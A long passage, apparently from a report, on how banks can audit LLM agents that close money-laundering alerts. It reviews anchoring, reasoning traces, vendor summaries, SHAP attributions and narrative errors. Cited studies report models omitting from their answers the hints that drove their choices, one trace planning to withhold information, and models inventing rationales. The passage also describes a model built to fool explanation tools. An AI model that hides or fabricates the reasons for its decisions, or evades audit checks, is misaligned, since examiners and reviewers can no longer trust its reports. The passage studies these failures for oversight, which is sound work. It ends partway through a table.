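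*More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) uses the term "error reproduction" for when a stored error influences new work and then becomes part of a new record. *MemDoctor* (2026) traced planted errors through the memory of one model, Qwen3-VL-30B. At the end of the dialogue, 80% of distorted records were still in memory, and 97% of the wrong answers quoted the distorted record. A reviewer who checked such a quotation would find the record and might accept the answer. The distortions raised the failure rate by 68 percentage points when no other evidence was available, but by only 10 points when other records or images supported the right answer. This is a reason to give agents the original documents as well as summaries of old cases.

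Agreement between agents can mislead in the same way. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes a hypothetical fraud system in which five agents share a base model and all miss the same new scheme, so the system reports high confidence that the transaction is legitimate. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), groups of agents were generally more prone to herding than a human benchmark and corrected themselves less consistently. Each group in its song-recommendation experiment consisted of copies of one model, as a bank's agents might.

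To count independent judgements, an examiner needs to know which earlier judgements each reviewer had seen. For an agent, the tool log can show this if it records every document the agent retrieved and any score or recommendation that other software added to the prompt. For human analysts, the bank would need a similar record of what was on the screen.

### Old errors in training and test labels

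A bank may also train or test its agent on past dispositions. Multerer and colleagues warn that money-laundering labels can be noisy or incomplete, especially for transactions marked as not suspicious. Banks usually stop investigating once they close an alert, so they have little chance to discover a mistake.

Suppose a bank tests an agent on 1,000 past alerts, of which analysts escalated 50 and closed 950, and 20 of the closures were wrong. An agent that repeats every old decision scores 100%. An agent that decides every case correctly scores 98% and appears to have raised 20 false alarms. If the bank trains on the same labels, it teaches the agent to close alerts like those 20. To detect wrong closures, the bank could reinvestigate a random sample of closed alerts without showing the investigators the old dispositions.

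### Hiding the label, swapping it or stating its weight

The easiest remedy is to warn the agent that old decisions may be wrong. In Yao and colleagues' experiment, a warning reduced the label effect in DeepSeek from 39.0 to 21.8 points. Kapetanovic and colleagues found that a warning prevented the loss of accuracy on the campaign messages but didn't help on a text-grading task. Warnings can also lead a model to rely less on good records. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), three models that had relied on a faulty record went back to the source texts after a warning and caught most of the errors they had missed, but their false alarms also returned.

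Blind first review is a stronger measure. The agent chooses a disposition without seeing the old closure, and the software saves that disposition before revealing the closure. Gong and colleagues found that answering first did not protect a model from a wrong message it read afterwards. The first answer therefore has to affect how the alert is handled, for example by sending any disagreement to a person. Even without that rule, the log becomes more informative, because a change between the two saved dispositions suggests that the closure influenced the agent, regardless of what the agent wrote in the case note.

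The first review may not be blind. Chaughule and colleagues hid the score from the judge, but the agent that gathered the evidence had already seen it. Traces of that agent's search, such as the number of wallet lookups and tool errors, still helped to predict whether the score was high or low, with an accuracy of 0.80, where guessing would give 0.5. An evidence-gathering agent that has seen Northstar's old closure may search less thoroughly and pass on too little evidence, which encourages another closure, so the bank has to hide the old closure from that agent too.

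Their blind design also sent more cases to people. With Qwen2.5 14B as the judge, the share of lawful transactions that reached a human rose from 57% to 73%, and the share of illicit ones rose from 45% to 100%, though there were only eight illicit transactions. With Llama 3.1 8B, every case went to a human.

Permanently hiding earlier judgements loses information. In Gong and colleagues' study, when the first agent was right, removing its message lowered the receivers' accuracy by more than 20 points. Gong and colleagues also calculated what share of the messages flagged by an error detector must be real errors for removing them to be worthwhile. The threshold was about 66% when 61% of the first agent's answers were wrong, and 94% when only 13% were wrong. Banks' past alert closures probably resemble the second case, since most alerts are false positives.

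Changing the earlier label, for instance from a closure to an escalation, and rerunning the case measures the label's influence, but the rerun can't serve as a live decision. Some change in the agent's decision is also reasonable, because an earlier disposition can be evidence. If an earlier escalation is twice as likely for suspicious customers as for innocent ones, and a closure half as likely, an escalation raises the 5% probability to 9.5% and a closure lowers it to 2.6%. A sensible agent might well escalate in one case and close in the other. The bank needs to estimate how much evidence an old disposition provides before it can call the response anchoring. It should also compare the agent's notes across runs that reach the same decision, because a label can change the explanation alone, an effect that *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) measures separately.

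Finally, the bank can require the agent to state how much weight it gave the earlier closure. Kraishan tested a simpler instruction, to restate every number in the prompt before answering. This reduced anchoring in all five scenarios, but with so few scenarios the result fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057). The instruction adds little cost and hides nothing from the agent. However, restating a number doesn't show how much it influenced the decision, and a statement such as "earlier closure given little weight" may itself be unfaithful. The bank can check such a statement by swapping the closure in a sample of cases and seeing whether the disposition changes as little as the statement implies.

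## Raw reasoning, vendor summaries and case notes as different records

The Northstar agent could write in its reasoning trace that it is following the earlier closure, and the bank may still have no record of it. Software, a second model or an analyst may produce several more texts before anything is archived, and each can leave that statement out. The evidence in this section comes from providers' documentation and an experiment with exam questions, not from bank alerts.

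### From the trace to the archive

| Record | Who or what writes it | What it can leave out | Can the bank recover the earlier text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning trace | The model that decides | Influences that the model never put into words | There is no earlier text |
| Reasoning summary | The provider's software, often a second model | Details, doubts and passing mentions in the trace | Not through the standard services of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google |
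| Final answer | The model that decides | Anything that appears only in the trace | Only if the bank runs an open-weight model or its host passes on the trace |
| Case note | The same model, a second model call or a template | Anything that the instructions or the form don't ask for | Yes, if the bank saved the answer |
| Edited case note | An analyst | Any sentence that the analyst deletes or rewrites | Yes, if the case system keeps old versions |

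The summary and the final answer both come from the trace, not from each other. A bad summary therefore can't change the disposition, but it can mislead anyone who later tries to understand that decision.

An analyst's edit can make a note more acceptable but less faithful. Suppose the Northstar agent writes, "Wire matches invoice. An analyst closed an earlier alert on this customer." The analyst deletes the second sentence because the bank's policy asks for evidence about the current activity. If the agent based its decision on the earlier closure, the analyst has removed the real reason. If the analyst instead reconsiders the whole file and makes the decision, a faithful note has to give the analyst's reasons, which may include having read the agent's recommendation first.

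The simple design in OpenAI's Northstar tutorial discards much of what the agent produces. The code doesn't request a reasoning summary, tells the provider not to store the response, and takes only the final assessment and the tool names from the run. When a reviewer rejects an assessment, the revised version replaces it. The history keeps the reviewer's decision, the reasons for it, and a note on the rework, but not the rejected text. A bank that copied this design without saving each version could prove that a reviewer had objected, but not what the agent had originally written.

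### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google return

In late 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not return the raw reasoning trace through their standard interfaces. OpenAI tells developers that it does not expose the model's raw reasoning. Anthropic says in its developer guide, *Thinking*, that no display setting returns it. Google says in *Gemini thinking* that customers pay for the full reasoning but receive only a summary.

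| Provider | Readable output by default | Readable reasoning on request | Encrypted reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Answer | Summary | Yes, by default when OpenAI doesn't store the response |
| Anthropic (recent models) | Answer | Summary | Yes, with each block of reasoning |
| Google | Answer | Summary | Yes, with each reasoning step |

Google's entry may be out of date because Google Cloud's guide *Thinking*, as it stood in August 2026, covered models up to Gemini 3.7 Flash but not Gemini 4. According to the same guide, Agent Studio users see summaries of the model's thinking, although an earlier passage says they can view the "full thinking process".

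Using a model through another company doesn't necessarily give a bank access to the full reasoning. AWS's *Thinking encryption* describes the same arrangement for Claude models on Amazon's cloud, where that reasoning comes back encrypted. A bank that buys a finished agent from a compliance vendor may not even get the summary unless the vendor requests it and passes it on.

Vendor summaries are easy to mistake for raw reasoning because they can use the first person. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for the capital of France, and the summary begins, "I'm looking at a straightforward question". Anthropic uses a second model to summarize the first model's reasoning. An archive that files such summaries under "agent reasoning" will mislead an examiner about where the text came from.

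An empty reasoning field is also ambiguous. On most of Anthropic's current models, the field is empty unless the customer asks for a summary. The model may also skip reasoning on a simple request, and Anthropic sometimes withholds part of the reasoning for safety reasons, though the response format differs in those cases. Google may return no summary if the model reasoned very little, which could be common for routine false positives. Summaries can also fail for technical reasons. JD42 reported on OpenAI's developer forum, in *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*, that one type of summary had stopped arriving. Unless the bank logs its settings and the complete response for each run, it may be unable to tell later whether the model didn't reason or the software didn't keep the text.

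In *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic*, McCanna describes opening the saved session logs of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to read its reasoning and finding a 600-character encrypted signature but no text. He adds that access to the full reasoning requires an enterprise agreement. Anthropic's guide lists no setting for it, so a bank that wants raw traces would have to ask Anthropic.

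### What a bank can do with encrypted reasoning

The encrypted copy lets a model continue its earlier reasoning, for example after a tool returns a result. The customer stores the copy and sends it back to the provider, which decrypts it, but the bank can't read it.

A customer may even be unable to have a model continue from its earlier encrypted reasoning. OpenAI discards this reasoning if the customer switches to another model family and, from GPT-6.2 onwards, if the customer edits the conversation before it. Anthropic's newest models run a similar check, and the service can reject a request if the conversation has been edited. A bank that archives the encrypted text for five years will have a sign that the model reasoned about the alert, but no readable account of its reasoning.

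If the bank sent the encrypted reasoning back with the question "Why did you close this alert?", the reply would be a new rationale written after the decision. Several Claude models may also refuse to reproduce their internal reasoning in an answer, and Anthropic tells developers to read the summaries instead. Asking for the reasons behind a decision about an alert is a slightly different request, but a bank should check that its case-note prompt doesn't trigger such refusals.

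A count of the reasoning tokens (the word fragments that models process) helps the bank judge how much a summary leaves out. All three providers charge for the full reasoning, and OpenAI and Google report its length. If 4,000 tokens of reasoning on Northstar are summarized in three sentences, the bank knows that most of the detail is missing, but it can't tell which details.

### Why providers withhold the trace, and what open-weight models allow

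The providers say little about their motives in these guides. Anthropic writes that summaries keep the benefits of reasoning while "preventing misuse", but doesn't say what misuse it means. OpenAI says it discards encrypted reasoning when customers switch models partly to prevent distillation, which is training another model to imitate the first from its outputs. It doesn't give this as a reason for hiding the text, but the same concern would explain that too, since a readable trace would be valuable training material for a competitor. Google gives no reason.

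These are reasons for protecting the model, and they don't depend on whether the reasoning is faithful. A bank may legitimately need the trace, but the standard services make no exception for compliance records.

A bank that runs an open-weight model on its own servers can save the entire trace as plain text, next to the answer and the tool log. It can later compare these records, write its own summaries without losing the original, and use methods that need access to the model's activations. If another company hosts the model, the bank depends on that company to return the trace. The trace may also be cut short, because software usually limits how much a model can write. Even a complete trace can leave out what influenced the decision, as the hint experiments found.

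### Admissions that appear in the trace but not in the answer

In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (March 2026), Young measured how much a reader misses by seeing only the answer. He reused the runs from his hint experiment with twelve open-weight models and six kinds of hint. He filtered them slightly differently this time, which left 10,506 cases in which the model chose the wrong option the hint suggested. He then searched the trace and the answer separately for words connected with the hint, such as "professor" or "expert" when the hint cited a Stanford professor.

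Young found such words in both texts in 32.4% of cases, only in the trace in 55.4%, only in the answer in 0.5%, and in neither in 11.8%. He calls the trace-only pattern thinking-answer divergence. By this measure, someone who read only the answers would find an acknowledgement in 33% of cases, compared with 88% for someone who read both texts.

| Hint | Cases | Mentioned in the trace but not in the answer |
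|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 652 | 72.2% |
| Unethical | 3,239 | 62.7% |
| Grader | 2,854 | 56.2% |
| Metadata | 1,538 | 55.4% |
| Visual pattern (order of the options) | 186 | 40.9% |
| Sycophancy | 2,037 | 38.7% |

The consistency hint, which resembles an old disposition in a customer's file, had the largest gap. It appeared in neither text in about 17% of its cases, and in only about one answer in ten. The professor's opinion appeared in both texts in 58.8% of cases.

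The rate varied even more between models than between hints. It was 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B and 23.7% for DeepSeek-R1, but above 80% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, GPT-OSS-120B, MiniMax-M2.5, OLMo-3.1-32B-Think and Step-3.5-Flash. None of GPT-OSS-120B's 819 answers contained a word connected with the hint. Yet when Claude Sonnet 4 judged the models' traces in Young's earlier paper, GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale had the highest acknowledgement rates of the twelve. A bank that chose either model for its informative traces, but filed only its answers, would lose most of that information.

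Young also read more than 60 cases to see how the answers left out the hint. Usually the answer was a single letter with no reasons. Some answers described the source more vaguely, for example as "the given information" when the prompt had described unauthorised access to an answer key.

A few answers contained reasons that were not in the trace. For a question about diabetes and urinary catheters, DeepSeek-R1's trace included the point that high blood sugar promotes bacterial growth, which supported option B. Its answer defended the hinted option D by saying that diabetic patients produce more dilute urine, so fewer minerals build up on the catheter. Another trace, from GPT-OSS-120B, included a plan to omit information: "I will not explicitly state 'D is false' in the final reasoning". Young doesn't report how often either happened.

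### How far the gap applies to case notes

The 55.4% figure is a poor estimate for bank alerts because so many of the answers were single letters. A case note has to give reasons, which could lead a model to mention the earlier closure more often, or to invent a better reason, as DeepSeek-R1 did with the catheter.

The word search may also exaggerate the gap. Young's keywords included common words such as "consistent", "source" and "pattern", which can appear in a trace without referring to the hint. The traces were typically more than 4,000 tokens long and many answers were very short, so accidental matches were much more likely in the traces. The search also misses paraphrases, which is why Young describes it as conservative. He argues that the gap can't be a measurement artefact because the opposite pattern almost never occurs, but this doesn't settle the question, since the difference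 in length would produce the same imbalance. About 6.5% of the cases reached a limit on output length, which may have cut off some acknowledgements. Young estimates that this adds at most about 3 points to the overall rate.

The examples from his reading don't depend on the word search, and they show that a trace can contain a reason that the answer omits or contradicts. If a bank files only the Northstar agent's answer, later reviewers can't tell when this has happened. Rerunning the alert would produce a new trace rather than recover the original. With a closed model, the bank has to request a summary at the time of the call, but it may not know it needs one until an examiner asks about the case.

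### How accurate the summaries are

Anthropic writes that summarisation "preserves the key ideas" of the reasoning, but its guide, like OpenAI's and Google's, gives no figure for how often a summary omits something that mattered. An examiner may need details that a programmer wouldn't consider key. In a trace with twenty sentences about deposits and invoices, a single remark that an analyst closed the last alert could look like background, even if the agent's decision depended on it.

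Testing this requires both the trace and the summary, and for closed models usually only the provider has both. Outside researchers could summarise the traces of an open-weight model and count what the summaries leave out, but this would measure their own summariser, not the one OpenAI, Anthropic or Google uses.

### Two errors that a reader cannot separate

A summary can misreport the trace, which can itself misreport how the agent reached its decision. An accurate summary of an unfaithful trace is still unfaithful to the decision. A poor summary can also be right about the decision by luck, for example if it gives the old closure as the main reason when the trace only mentions it in passing, and it really was the main reason.

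Suppose the agent closed the Northstar alert because of the earlier closure and the owner's familiar-sounding English surname, and the invoice made no difference. The trace reads, "An analyst closed the last alert on this customer as harmless. The invoice also matches the wire. Close." This omits the surname. The summary reads, "Checked the wire against the supplier's invoice and found that they match," which leaves out the earlier closure as well. The case note also cites the invoice, so a reviewer who compares it with the summary finds that they agree. Their agreement is weak evidence of why the agent closed the alert, because both texts come from the same trace.

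The losses multiply. If a trace mentions an influence with probability t, and the summary keeps that mention with probability s, then

P(summary mentions the influence) = t × s,

as long as the summariser never adds an influence that the trace left out. Take 100 alerts that an agent closed because of an earlier closure, with t = 0.8 and s = 0.75, both invented. The closure appears in 80 traces and 60 summaries. Of the 40 summaries that omit it, 20 had nothing to report and 20 dropped what was there. If the answers kept the admission as rarely as in Young's experiment, in about 37% of the cases where the trace contained it, only about 30 of the 100 answers would mention the earlier closure.

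A bank could estimate how often the summaries omit an influence that mattered by changing the earlier closure and rerunning the alerts. The test would give a combined rate of about 60%, but it wouldn't show whether the traces or the summaries were at fault, and the remedy depends on which it is. A more detailed summary might recover some of the 20 admissions that the summariser dropped, but not the other 20, which the model never wrote down. Similarly, the raw Northstar trace would show the earlier closure but not the influence of the surname, which the bank could find only by changing the name.

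## Feature attributions compared with written rationales

If a conventional statistical model raised an alert like Northstar's, the bank can keep a feature attribution as well as a case note. A feature attribution is a set of numbers that divides the model's score among its inputs. These numbers are linked arithmetically to the score, while a written rationale has no such link to the agent's decision. But they explain only why the model raised the alert, not why the agent closed it. One system in this section runs on a real bank's money-laundering alerts. The other evidence comes mostly from fraud, credit, employment and education data, or from general questions.

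### How a monitoring model reaches a score

OCBC, a bank in Singapore, uses such a model to find money mules, people whose accounts receive the proceeds of fraud and pass them on. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. The bank describes each customer with 280 numbers, such as the ratio of incoming to outgoing payments over the past week and the days since the customer last opened an account. The model is a large collection of small decision trees. Each tree applies a few yes-or-no tests to the numbers and adds to or subtracts from a running total, which the bank converts into a probability. The model scores 20,000 to 30,000 cases a week, and a score of 0.8 or more raises an alert. In live use, analysts confirmed 89% of these alerts as mules, compared with 61% for the bank's rule-based system.

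Nobody can follow all those trees by eye, so OCBC uses SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. SHAP is based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. It treats the model's inputs as the players and the change in the score as the payoff.

Suppose a simple model had scored Northstar using two inputs, the cash pattern (three deposits just under $10,000) and the rapid movement of the money out of the account.

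| Patterns present | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 |
| Cash pattern alone | 0.50 |
| Rapid movement alone | 0.30 |
| Both | 0.80 |

The method adds the patterns one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the increases from each pattern. The cash pattern raises the score by 0.40 if it comes first and by 0.50 if it comes second, so its share is 0.45. Rapid movement raises it by 0.20 if it comes first and by 0.30 if it comes second, so its share is 0.25. The shares add up to 0.70, the full rise from 0.10 to 0.80. Together, the two patterns raise the score by 0.10 more than the sum of their separate effects, and the method splits that extra amount equally between them.

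For any number of inputs, the share of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that excludes i. Here n is the number of inputs, |S| is the number in S, and v(S) is the score when the model receives only the inputs in S. The fraction is the proportion of orderings in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. With two inputs, this fraction is one half for each S.

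With 280 inputs there are too many sets to try, but a version called TreeSHAP calculates the shares quickly by using the structure of the trees. OCBC's shares add up in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), not in probability, so a share of 0.34 does not mean 34 percentage points.

### What the arithmetic guarantees

Lundberg and Lee call the adding-up property local accuracy. They also require that a missing input gets no share and that an input's share never falls when the model changes to make that input count for more. Only the Shapley division meets all three conditions. Because the shares must add up, a reviewer can see that a report on Northstar listing only the cash pattern's 0.45 leaves 0.25 unaccounted for.

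The shares describe the model, not the causes of crime. In OCBC's model, the customer's age had the largest average share, and older customers tended to score higher. Zhang and colleagues suggest that older people may be more vulnerable to recruitment as mules. The pattern could also reflect which mules the police and the bank's analysts had already caught, since the model learned from those cases.

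The shares also depend on the starting point. The example above compares Northstar with a customer that shows neither pattern. Suppose the bank instead compares it with wholesalers that all deposit cash this way but don't move the money on the same day. The model is unchanged, but the starting score is now 0.50. The cash pattern's share falls to zero, and rapid movement accounts for the whole rise of 0.30. Both divisions are correct for their own comparisons. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) points out, for credit refusals, that shares that add up exactly account for the chosen comparison but don't show that it was appropriate. If a bank archives the shares without the comparison group, the explanation is incomplete.

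Even the format of an input can change its attribution. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) gives an example in which a person's age of 30 has a large share of the attribution when SHAP runs on exact ages, and a smaller share when all ages under 50 are grouped together.

### When inputs overlap

Most models can't run with an input missing, so the software has to fill in a value. The marginal version of SHAP takes that value from customers in general, while the conditional version takes it from customers who resemble this one on the known inputs. If inputs are correlated, the two versions can attribute very different shares of the model's output to the same input.

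Suppose a model does not use rapid movement of money as an input to its score, which is 0.80 with the cash pattern and 0.10 without it. Suppose both patterns are rare and always occur together. Marginal SHAP gives the cash pattern the full 0.70. Conditional SHAP gives about 0.35 to each pattern because rapid movement implies the cash pattern, so half the credit goes to an input the model never uses. Marginal SHAP avoids this, but it requires scoring imaginary customers who show one pattern without the other.

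*MCIR* (2026) treats this as a difference in what is being measured, not as a failure of Shapley values. That is fair, but a reader of the log still needs to know whether the software computed conditional or marginal values. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP conditionally, then simplified the calculation by assuming independent inputs. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of widely used software such as TreeSHAP default to the marginal version.

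Some critics object to using Shapley values for explanation at all. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) argued that the game-theoretic problem they solve doesn't match what people want from an explanation. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) constructed cases in which exact Shapley values gave weight to irrelevant inputs and none to relevant ones. Those cases prove that such errors can happen, but not that they are common in bank models.

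A more practical problem is that retraining a model can change how its inputs are ranked. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved that when inputs are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful to the model, stable under retraining and complete. For example, SHAP might rank income first in about half of 20 retrained versions of a credit model and the debt-to-income ratio first in the rest. Caraker et al. found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They propose averaging each input's share over at least 25 retrained models and reporting a tie where two inputs are interchangeable.

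OCBC's inputs probably overlap heavily, because the bank calculates the same ratios over 7, 30, 90 and 180 days. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the overlap and suggest that SHAP handles it because SHAP works on the model's output, but that doesn't settle how to divide the credit between near-duplicate inputs. The bank can at least keep the exact version of the model that raised each alert, because recalculating the shares a year later on a retrained model may give a different main reason for the same customer.

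### Rival methods and deliberately misleading models

LIME, an alternative to SHAP, makes slightly altered copies of a case, scores them, and fits a simple formula to the results. A 2022 study by Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on four benchmarks. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that the median rank correlation between methods that people treat as interchangeable was below 0.5, where 1 means identical rankings. It argues that many of these disagreements are unsurprising because the methods calculate different quantities. A bank that finds two methods in conflict should therefore first check that they use the same output and the same baseline. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) found that SHAP values can also differ between models that make the same predictions.

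Someone can also build a model to fool the explanation software, as Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes the attack as a biased model paired with a harmless one and a detector. SHAP and LIME create artificial cases that often look unlike real data. The detector recognizes these cases and sends them to the harmless model, while real customers get the biased one.

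*Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) repeated the attack with models that decided only on a protected characteristic. SHAP and LIME ranked unrelated features as most important. One evaluation measure, AXE, always scored the correct explanation above the misleading ones. However, *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) notes that no detection strategy can eliminate such manipulation in general. A bank has most reason to worry when a vendor supplies both the model and its explanations and doesn't let the bank inspect either.

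### What a written rationale can add

SHAP can divide the score only among the model's inputs. For Northstar, it can't attribute any of the score to the supplier's invoice, or to the lack of any record of where the cash came from, unless the bank has turned those facts into inputs. *Knowledge-Integrated Representation Learning for Crypto Anomaly Detection under Extreme Label Scarcity* (2026) makes a similar criticism. In the paper's test, the main factors according to SHAP were a payment's value, year and day of the week, although laundering often shows in a chain of payments, such as money fanning out to many accounts. The paper goes too far in calling SHAP fundamentally unable to capture such patterns. OCBC's model has inputs that count a customer's connections, and SHAP can give those a share of the score, although a share for "number of connected customers" doesn't describe the route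 the money took.

A written rationale can describe that route and cite the documents. It can also identify gaps. For example, Torres and colleagues require their agent to separate supporting evidence from contradicting or missing evidence. However, the parts of a rationale don't have to sum to a total, so if the invoice note omits the earlier closure, the reader sees no unexplained remainder.

| | Feature attribution for Northstar | Written rationale for Northstar |
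|---|---|---|
| Decision it explains | The model's score of 0.80 | The agent's closure of the alert |
| Content | Cash pattern +0.45, rapid movement +0.25 | "Outgoing wire of $28,200 matches supplier invoice on file." |
| Origin | A calculation on the scoring model | Text from a language model |
| What it can cite | The model's inputs | Any document, or a gap in the file |
| Arithmetical check | Shares must add up to 0.70 | None |
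| Main weakness | Shares change with the baseline | May omit what decided the case |

The two columns concern different decisions, so they don't contradict each other. They become confusing if the agent copies the attribution into its note. "Alert driven by cash deposits and rapid movement" may faithfully explain why the model raised the alert, but it gives no reason for closing it.

### Why token-level attribution doesn't fill the gap

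Similar shares would be useful for the agent's own decision, but they are harder to calculate. Attribution methods for language models assign a number to each token the model has read. But a language model produces its answer one token at a time, and each new token becomes an input to the next, whereas a scoring model produces a single number.

Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, measured how much attribution goes to a model's own earlier words, using a small open-weight model and 120 factual questions. The words the model had just written received 29% of the attribution, and the question received 25%. It would be a mistake, which Nguyen calls the self-attribution fallacy, to conclude from such a result that the prompt hardly mattered. The model's own words may be the best predictor of its next word, but something in the prompt led the model to write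 them.

*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) traces influence on a model's output back through the intermediate text. Suppose the Northstar agent writes "this pattern is normal for the customer" and then "close", and 0.8 of the attribution for "close" falls on that sentence and 0.2 on the earlier closure. If the sentence's own attribution is split equally between the earlier closure and the invoice, the earlier closure would get 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6 and the invoice 0.4. A method that counted only direct influence on "close" would give the invoice nothing.

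Walker and Ewetz report average gains in faithfulness of up to 40% on models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. But their method rescales the attribution shares to add up to 1, so the total does not show that the shares account for a change in the decision. The method also discards negative influences, so a record that pushed the agent towards escalation would disappear from the result. Such methods also don't always find an explanation. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) traced influence through a model's internal states but left a substantial share of the model's errors on a mathematics benchmark unexplained.

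Shapley values for an agent's inputs are possible in principle, but *llmSHAP* (2025) points out that the standard theory assumes the same input always produces the same output, and that each run of a language model takes a lot of computation. A bank could treat Northstar's invoice, earlier alert and customer file as three inputs and rerun the agent with every combination of them. At 100 runs for each of the eight combinations, explaining one alert would take 800 investigations. The result would depend on how the bank removed each document, just as a conventional model's shares depend on the baseline.

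AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, calculated SHAP values for four small language models that predicted bankruptcies, loan repayments and licence expirations from tables of data. Even with an approximation that reduces the number of model calls, a case with 21 inputs took about 440. They then asked each model whether a given input had a positive, negative or neutral effect, and to explain its answer. On average, the answers matched the direction of the SHAP values for 29% to 57% of inputs, depending on the model, where guessing would match 33%. These results are limited evidence about case notes because the researchers asked about each input in general, not about a decision the model had just made, and the models predicted little better than chance on some of the tasks.

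### Attributions rewritten as prose

*Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2026) describes institutions that combine the two kinds of explanation by having a language model turn SHAP values into sentences. This can make the values easier to understand. OCBC first gave its analysts charts of SHAP values, which they found slow to read. In a medical test reported in *NEURON* (2026), SHAP output scored 0.27 out of 1 for how well it helped people make sense of a prediction, while written narratives scored 0.79 and still covered 94% of the attribution.

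Unlike an agent's case note, a narrative written from SHAP values has a reference that software can check it against. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) had five language models write narratives from the three largest SHAP values for each of 400 unfavourable decisions on credit, promotion, remedial classes and law school admission. Another model extracted the claims from each narrative, and the researchers counted how often the narratives gave the right value for an input, the right sign (whether the input raised or lowered the predicted risk) and the right rank.

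| Model | Value correct | Sign correct | Rank correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |

Sign errors are the most dangerous for a compliance note, because the narrative cites a real fact but reverses its effect on the decision. In 86% of them, the narrative presented an input that had helped the person as a reason for the unfavourable decision. GPT-4o mini did this with one to five years of work experience in 37 of 39 cases. Its text sounded sensible, since more experience might well suggest a stable employee, but those years had counted in the person's favour in the scoring model.

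The models also invented reasons when the attribution contained none. For a third of the students, the three largest shares all pointed towards passing, but the decision was remedial classes. Two models then described strengths as weaknesses, for instance by telling students with no failed classes that they had "faced challenges in the past". A bank could face the same problem when an alert's score is just above the threshold but its largest shares lower the score.

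These errors were more common for women in the promotion data. GPT-4o mini gave the right sign for the most important input in 70% of men's cases but only 37% of women's, because more women had the amount of experience that it misread. Hiding gender from the model would not have corrected this. Narratives from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 did not differ significantly in accuracy between groups.

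Accuracy per input also understates how many narratives contain a mistake. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) started with 100 narratives, each covering four inputs. In these, 99.0% of values, 95.8% of signs and 90.0% of ranks were correct, yet 31 narratives contained at least one error. This batch was the worst of four, chosen to leave room for improvement. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then extracted the claims, ordinary software compared them with the SHAP table, and any errors were sent back for a rewrite. After three rounds of narratives, only 3 of the 100 still contained an error. Adding another agent to improve the flow of the text lowered rank accuracy on four of the five datasets.

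OCBC's system is the closest to compliance work, but its test was smaller. A language model receives the ten largest shares for an alert and writes a list of red flags. Blinded evaluators rated the output of three open-weight models on 20 alerts. GPT-OSS-120B, which the bank chose, averaged 4.20 out of 5 for factual accuracy, ahead of Qwen3-Next-80B at 3.65 and Gemma 3 27B at 2.55. The models' most common errors included exaggerating SHAP values, occasionally by a factor of ten, and misreading the ratio of incoming to outgoing payments. The ratings don't measure how often the models made errors. All 20 alerts were confirmed mules, so the test doesn't show what the model would write when asked for red flags about an innocent customer.

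One of OCBC's published narratives says that "the entity has been around for a considerable time (over 32 years)" and suggests misuse of "established accounts". The number is probably the customer's age, because the model's inputs include days since birth. The analyst confirmed the alert, which shows that the customer was a mule but not that the explanation was right. People make such mistakes too, as when Zhang and colleagues write that low account activity pushes the SHAP values down, which means lower risk, but then conclude that inactive accounts are a stronger sign of a mule.

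Limiting the text to ten inputs may also leave out a lot. Across 400 customers, the 15 inputs with the largest average shares made up only about 46% of the total. *Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model* (2026) uses a stricter check that would show how much is missing, because the baseline, the cited shares and a stated remainder must add up to the score. For Northstar, the sum is 0.10 + 0.45 + 0.25 = 0.80, with no remainder.

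Better explanations of a score may not lead to better decisions. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) tested eight versions of Shapley values in 3,735 case reviews by 37 people, including professional fraud analysts. The screen showed a chart and short written reasons based on these values. No version made the reviewers reliably more accurate than they were without an explanation, but three raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by 49% to 58%. If analysts who review an agent's work react the same way, a well-explained score could make them more willing to approve the agent's disposition without making them better at spotting a wrong one.

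## Testing whether a rationale matches the decision

To test the agent's explanation for closing the Northstar alert, a bank has to check the case note against its own records and rerun the agent on altered files. It has no reference value for the explanation, whereas OCBC can compare a sentence about a SHAP value with the value itself. Only one experiment in this section used money-laundering alerts, and those were synthetic. The others used material such as trivia, exam questions and simulated office tools.

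The table orders the checks from the easiest to those that reveal most about faithfulness.

| Check | What the bank does for Northstar | What a pass establishes |
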